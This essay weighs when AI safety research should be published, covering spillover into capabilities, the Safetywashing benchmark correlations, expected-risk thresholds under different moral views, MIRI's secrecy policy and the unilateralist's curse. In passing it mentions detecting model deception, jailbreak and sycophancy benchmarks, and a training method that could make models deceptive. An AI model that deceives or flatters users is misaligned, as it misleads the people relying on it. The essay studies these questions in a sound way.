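Interpretability's small effect on capabilities so far may not be very reassuring. Hobbhahn and Chan think it will probably help capabilities about as much as it helps alignment, so it may have done little for capabilities because it hasn't yet done much for either. One researcher they consulted thought that reliably detecting deception might require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand. Anyone who understood models that well could probably build much better ones.

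Recent work suggests that publishing safety research could speed up AI. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports early success in using signals from inside a model to improve reinforcement learning, for example by letting its attention patterns help determine what to reward. But models designed to be easy to understand still usually perform worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). Companies therefore have little commercial reason to adopt the designs that might help safety most.

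### When safety scores measure capability

Some research called safety work may be capability research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of this in the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to measure safety. It took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation and gave each model one capability score.

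Next they scored every safety test so that higher meant safer, and checked whether ranking the models by capability gave the same order as ranking them by safety. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.89 |
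| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

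The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the first four safety tests in the table tracked general ability at least as closely as another capability test would. Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined tracked general ability closely. A company could raise its score on these benchmarks by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

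The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it also rewards being right. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

Later research partly supports this. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safe behaviour. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the most capable models often had lower safety scores. By contrast, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming more aligned on several measures as they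 become more capable, though not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

These results may conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Correlations from small samples are also unreliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. The rate at which models correctly recognized harmless behaviour had a correlation with general knowledge of 0.85 among the first nine models, but 0.16 among twenty. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared among eighteen. Safety benchmarks are also narrow. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81 percent tested only for known risks.

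These correlations don't measure spillover directly. A safety test score may correlate with capability because bigger models do better on the test, even if research aimed at the test does nothing to make models more capable. A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover either. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't rise with capability in the table, but a company that achieves it may be able to sell a model it would otherwise have withheld.

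### Why nobody can count the days

To work out how far a paper moved AI forward, one would need to know how much its result sped up progress and how much later someone else would have found it. If the result makes progress faster by a fraction *a*, and others would have found it *D* days later, it brings AI forward by roughly

*a* × *D*.

A method that speeds up progress by 5 percent brings AI forward by about five weeks if others would have taken two more years to find it, and by about four and a half days if they would have taken three months. Nobody can observe this delay, *D*, because it depends on what would have happened without the paper. In the case of RLHF, Christiano and colleagues cited experiments with human feedback going back to 2009, so others already had the basic idea. But it's hard to say when a company would have made it work on large language models.

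One of Christiano's critics thought that his work on RLHF did no good if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. The reply was that doing things sooner matters, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. A small *D* reduces the harm from spillover, but it also reduces the safety benefit, because others would soon have made the same safety advance. People who defend a paper by saying that its result was inevitable therefore can't also claim much credit for its safety benefit.

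The effect of publishing is also hard to separate from the effect of doing the research. OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT with RLHF without publishing anything, and much of the later investment was a response to the product. H3 is a clearer case of spillover through publication, because its designers learned about induction heads from another group's paper.

Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few findings, like the original transformer paper, to have most of the impact. Someone who has published five minor results without doing harm has therefore learned very little about what would happen if they published a major one.

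## When should safety research be published?

A researcher usually has to decide whether to publish a safety result before anyone knows how much it will speed up AI. She can still work out how much the paper would have to improve safety to make up for a given speedup, though the answer depends partly on whose lives she counts.

### A paper that costs ten days

Suppose that publishing a paper would bring transformative AI forward by ten days. Suppose also that a launch carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and that safety work lowers this risk by 10 percent a year. (These figures are only an illustration.) Losing ten days of safety work raises the risk by about

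0.20 × 0.105 × 10/365 ≈ 0.00058,

or 0.06 percentage points, where 0.105 is the continuous version of a 10 percent yearly fall. A total utilitarian loses almost nothing by reaching the future ten days later, so she should publish only if the result itself lowers the risk by more than 0.06 points.

The paper doesn't have to lower the risk as much if she counts only people now alive. About 1.7 million of them, or 0.021 percent, die every ten days. If AI would prevent all these deaths from the day it launched, and people had an 80 percent chance of surviving the launch, publishing would gain about 0.017 percentage points. The paper would then have to lower the risk by only 0.041 points. If AI would prevent half of these deaths, the paper would have to lower the risk by about 0.05 points.

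The whole safety field needs ten days to lower the risk by 0.058 points, so a total utilitarian should ask whether the paper is worth more than ten days of the field's work. If only people now alive count, the threshold is seven days.

| Risk at launch | Bar for a total utilitarian | Bar for people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.014 points | none |
| 20 percent | 0.058 points | 0.041 points |
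| 50 percent | 0.144 points | 0.134 points |

If the risk is 5 percent, people now alive would gain from the paper even if it did nothing for safety, because on these assumptions they should already want AI to launch.

Prioritarians could support or oppose publication. An 80-year-old has about a 0.15 percent chance of dying in ten days, so at a 20 percent launch risk they gain from the paper even if it is useless for safety. A ten-year-old gains only if the paper reduces that risk by almost the full 0.058 percentage points. Giving extra weight to the old and the ill lowers the required reduction, but only to zero if the weighted death rate is about 2.6 percent a year, more than three times the actual rate. The fair innings view keeps the required reduction close to the ten-year-old's.

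At a 20 percent risk, these moral views differ less than the factual estimates do. Guesses about RLHF ranged from a few days to eight weeks or more, and at eight weeks the total utilitarian's bar would be 0.32 points instead of 0.06.

### Consent and the duty to warn

Nobody has agreed to the extra risk from those ten days, but publishing is still easier to justify than launching. If the paper lowers the risk by more than 0.058 points, it improves both the child's and the 80-year-old's chances of survival, so neither has much to object to. A smaller reduction may help the old but harm the child. A researcher who takes consent seriously but can't ask billions of people could therefore use the child's threshold, which here is almost the same as the total utilitarian's.

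The researcher might demand a larger benefit if she thinks contributing to a danger is worse than failing to prevent one. Counting the added risk double would raise the required benefit to about 0.12 points. But a company that uses her paper to build something dangerous bears most of the blame, which weakens the case for demanding more.

AI companies have a stronger duty to share safety results than independent researchers, because their own products create the danger. A carmaker that discovers a fault in a brake used throughout the industry should warn people, even if the warning helps its rivals build better cars, but it needn't publish the design of its new brake. Similarly, an AI company could announce that a common training method makes models deceptive without disclosing everything it learned during the investigation.

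### Why openness helps

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), called sharing safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. One of his reasons is that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. A model that can't write working code fails visibly, whereas one with a hidden safety problem may seem fine for years. Outsiders are less likely to share the developers' optimism, and may also be more willing to work on safety, since its benefits go to everyone and not mainly to the company that pays for it.

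Publishing safety research lets other developers learn about new methods and adopt them. It also attracts newcomers and gives academics, whose careers depend on papers, a reason to work on safety. Researchers also tend to be more careful when they expect strangers to check their work.

Secrecy may be especially harmful to the development of tools. A comment quoted in the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* compares interpretability software to early cars, which their users made good through thousands of small improvements. The commenter would accept AI capabilities being six months further along in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. In the example above, losing six months adds about one percentage point of risk, so the tools would have to be very useful to make up for that, which is possible.

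### Why some results should stay private

The difficulty lies in Bostrom's proviso about revealing too much else. He thought openness in general would have only a modest effect on how soon AI arrives, and worried more that it would make the race closer. If a safety method takes six months to install once the AI is otherwise finished, a developer with a year's lead can install it and still be first. A developer whose rivals have the same algorithms may have to skip it. A close race also makes it harder to use a safe system that runs more slowly than an unsafe one.

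So it matters which ten days a paper takes away. Suppose the paper helps rivals catch up and so shortens the leader's final pause by ten days, during which safety might be improving at a yearly rate of 70 percent, as in Bostrom's later scenario. The loss is then about 0.66 percentage points, over eleven times as much as in the first example.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give a reason to expect that rivals would benefit from publication. They focus mainly on deliberate misuse of AI research, but suggest that their framework also applies to careless use. The most capable groups could often make a discovery themselves, and the least capable couldn't use it, so publication makes the most difference to those in between. In AI, these might be companies somewhat behind the leader.

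Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against copying the habits of computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the maker time to fix it. That works because a fix often takes only weeks and reaches users automatically. People's trust in a familiar voice on the telephone is much harder to fix, and criminals had already exploited it with a fake recording of a chief executive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. A result that brings AI forward is even harder to deal with, because no software update can restore the lost time.

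A researcher who withholds a paper can still publish it later, but she can't undo publication. This favours waiting when the main uncertainty is about spillover into capabilities. The argument is weaker when transformative AI may arrive soon, because a safety result published after the system is deployed may come too late to help.

### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, has tested a policy of secrecy. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results internal unless they decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

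Soares, then MIRI's executive director, compared a theory of alignment to two kinds of mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer tracks the largest and smallest value each number could have. This makes errors visible but makes nothing faster, so publishing it couldn't speed up AI. Probability theory can't recognize pictures of cats by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop the neural networks that can. Soares thought that if a theory of alignment turned out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. If it was more like probability theory, the effect of publishing was much less clear, and he didn't think anyone could tell in advance which of the two it would resemble.

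He also thought secrecy helped researchers think. They had been avoiding ideas that might improve AI capabilities, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Writing for outsiders also took time. He admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with researchers elsewhere, and called this a real drawback.

According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), OpenAI had already predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its own publishing. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought MIRI's decision would at least produce data on what happens when a research group adopts such a policy.

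MIRI's private research hasn't produced much. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he was most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether this was due to poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a mistake in the theory, and he didn't blame secrecy. Most of MIRI's other work also stayed private by default, and in 2023 the institute began to prioritize policy and public communication over research.

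Outsiders might have found a mistake in MIRI's theory sooner if they had been able to read it, and they can't learn from a failure that MIRI hasn't described in detail. But publishing research that failed might have done little good. MIRI's experience is therefore weak evidence about secrecy in general, but it shows that a group can keep its ideas private for years without making the progress it hoped for.

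### Safety faster than capability

MIRI wanted time to consider which of its findings to develop further with "differential technological development" in mind, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole. The total utilitarian applies this strategy to the ten-day paper by judging whether the paper advances safety by more days than it advances AI.

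Gan (2026) applies the idea to computing power in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In a scenario that again assumes a 75 percent risk at full speed, a company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. The risk falls to 51 percent, although every new level of capability still arrives on its original date. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have had during the development period. Spillovers make such a plan harder to commit to in advance because they change how much must be given up.

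Some people discussing interpretability doubt that anyone can separate safety progress from capabilities progress. One compares neural networks to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for bombs and reactors. Another participant replies that publishing still helps safety relatively more, because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities.

Whether that answer works depends on how a result helps. Suppose safety researchers do 1,000 person-years of work each year and capability researchers do 10,000. If a paper saves each group 100 person-years by sparing it a long search, safety advances by about five weeks and capability by less than four days. But if the paper describes a tool that makes everyone 1 percent faster, both advance by the same amount, and safety gains nothing extra from being the smaller field. So the case for publishing is stronger for a specific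 finding that safety researchers need than for a general tool that everyone would use.

### The most optimistic researcher decides

Several groups often have the same result at about the same time, and only one of them has to publish it. Suppose ten researchers independently find something that would do more harm than good in public. Each is careful, but has a 10 percent chance of concluding that publication would help. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

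1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

If twenty researchers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that a harmful result is safe to publish, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 88 percent. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person in effect decides for the group, and that person is more likely than the others to be mistaken. This can happen even if all of them have good intentions.

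If the ten agreed to publish only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about one in 7,000. The real chance would be higher, because researchers who read the same papers and work at similar companies tend to make the same mistakes. Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If the paper were beneficial and each researcher had a 10 percent chance of thinking otherwise, at least one would block it 65 percent of the time.

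A researcher who can't arrange a vote on whether to publish can still consider whether others probably have the same result and have kept quiet. If so, she should take their silence as some evidence against publishing, unless they have a commercial reason to stay quiet.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish a result should ignore the chance that someone else will soon publish it, and ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The question is useful because people often say that withholding a result is pointless if someone else will soon publish it, and everyone can make the same excuse. But withholding a paper today does nothing for safety if a rival is certain to publish the same result tomorrow, so the rule works best for setting a policy that others might follow.

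### Between publishing everything and nothing

In the essay on interpretability, Hobbhahn and Chan recommend sharing riskier research with fewer people. A researcher can send a draft to a few trusted people, post it on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put it on a public preprint server or submit it to a large conference. They would at first send a basic insight into how neural networks learn only to a few trusted people. Techniques for detecting what a model has learned seem less risky to them, and another example of a known finding carries very little risk. They also tell beginners not to worry much, since a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to do serious harm.

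Researchers can also choose which parts of their work to release. Shevlane and Dafoe list the basic idea, detailed results, code, data, trained models and easy-to-use tools, each of which helps different people. A skilled team can rebuild the code from a good description, so withholding only the code mostly hinders less skilled teams.

Researchers can also delay publication, though the delay may not last long. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students built and published their own version, partly to show that holding the model back was futile.

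Private sharing can be better than publication even when it helps fewer people. Suppose publishing the ten-day paper would lower the risk by 0.05 points, while sending it only to the leading companies' safety teams would lower the risk by 0.04 points and bring AI forward by one day. After accounting for AI's earlier arrival, publication raises the risk by 0.008 points for a total utilitarian and gives people now alive a benefit equivalent to 0.009 points. Private sharing has a net benefit of about 0.035 points on either view. It would do less well if the paper leaked or if the companies' capability teams read it first.

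Companies face the same choice between audiences when they release models, and they decide case by case. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly, and proposed basing openness on an assessment of each model's risk. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but limit the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

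In cryptography, the decision about when to publish can depend on the stakes. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that if researchers release the code for an attack like the one on HAWK, anyone can check that it works, while a subtle improvement like the one on AES is harder to verify.

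On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. In their joint statement, they said they had told the US government first and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses. The National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend this research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), but they appeared to be continuing.

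This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning well. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes far longer than fixing one program, so publishing the methods now would help attackers more than defenders. A warning gives defenders most of what they need, though the public can't check it as it could check the attack on HAWK. The companies could publish the methods once people have switched to new cryptography. A safety paper that also advances capabilities has no date after which it becomes harmless, so the decision to withhold it is harder to review.

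### Publishing what safety computing produces

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, proposes that companies publish the work they do with computing power reserved for safety research. The main purpose is to make the rule reserving it enforceable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and much research is both. If a company has to publish whatever it does with this computing power, it has little reason to use it for capabilities, since it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

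The group would start with about 5 percent of a company's computing power, a small enough share to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities. Companies would publish the results and nearly all the code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any progress on capabilities was published. If the arrangement produced enough progress on safety and not too much on capabilities, the share could rise to 25 percent.

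One drawback of publishing is that companies might keep their newest models and methods out of the published experiments, which would make the research less relevant to the systems that matter most. Publication would also give rivals any remaining capability gains from safety research. In its modelling, the group assumes that using 25 percent of computing power for safety advances capabilities as much as using another 5 percent for capability research. Publishing is nearly the opposite of Hobbhahn and Chan's advice to show the riskiest findings to the fewest people.

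The proposal still makes sense if companies would otherwise relabel a lot of capability research as safety research. If they wouldn't, an alternative the group considers looks better, in which auditors privately check that the work is about safety, estimate how much it helps capabilities, and adjust the required share accordingly. But that brings back the difficult judgments that publication was supposed to avoid.

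### When the researcher doesn't know which view is right

Someone who isn't sure whether to count future generations can often avoid the question. In the private-sharing example, that option is better on both views than full publication or secrecy, so she should take it. She has to choose between the views only if she can't share the paper privately, perhaps because she knows nobody she can trust with it.

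Suppose she thinks total utilitarianism is 30 percent likely to be right and the person-affecting view 70 percent. She could maximize expected moral value by multiplying each option's value on each view by the probability that the view is right, adding the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. For the paper that lowers the risk by 0.05 points, she would weigh a 30 percent chance that publication loses 0.008 points against a 70 percent chance that it gains 0.009. If extinction is equally bad on both views, she should publish.

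But a total utilitarian thinks extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. If extinction is more than about 2.7 times as bad as those deaths on that view, she should withhold the paper. Given Bostrom's estimates of the number of future people, even a tiny probability that total utilitarianism is right would be enough to favor withholding it. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, while others think it shows that the theories have no common unit, so adding up their values makes no sense.

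In a moral parliament, each view instead gets delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is, and the delegates bargain before they vote. The person-affecting delegates have a 70 percent majority, so they could outvote the others and publish. But they gain little from this paper. They might offer the total utilitarians a veto over results with much larger spillovers in return for support on something they care about more, such as getting existing treatments to patients sooner. She would then publish most of her minor papers and hold back the few that might speed up AI a lot.

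The parliament can also include views that don't assign numbers to outcomes. Delegates who care about consent could insist that she warn people of any danger she finds, even if she keeps the method private. But there is no agreed rule for how the delegates should bargain, so she has to imagine the negotiations herself and may bias them toward what she already wanted to do.
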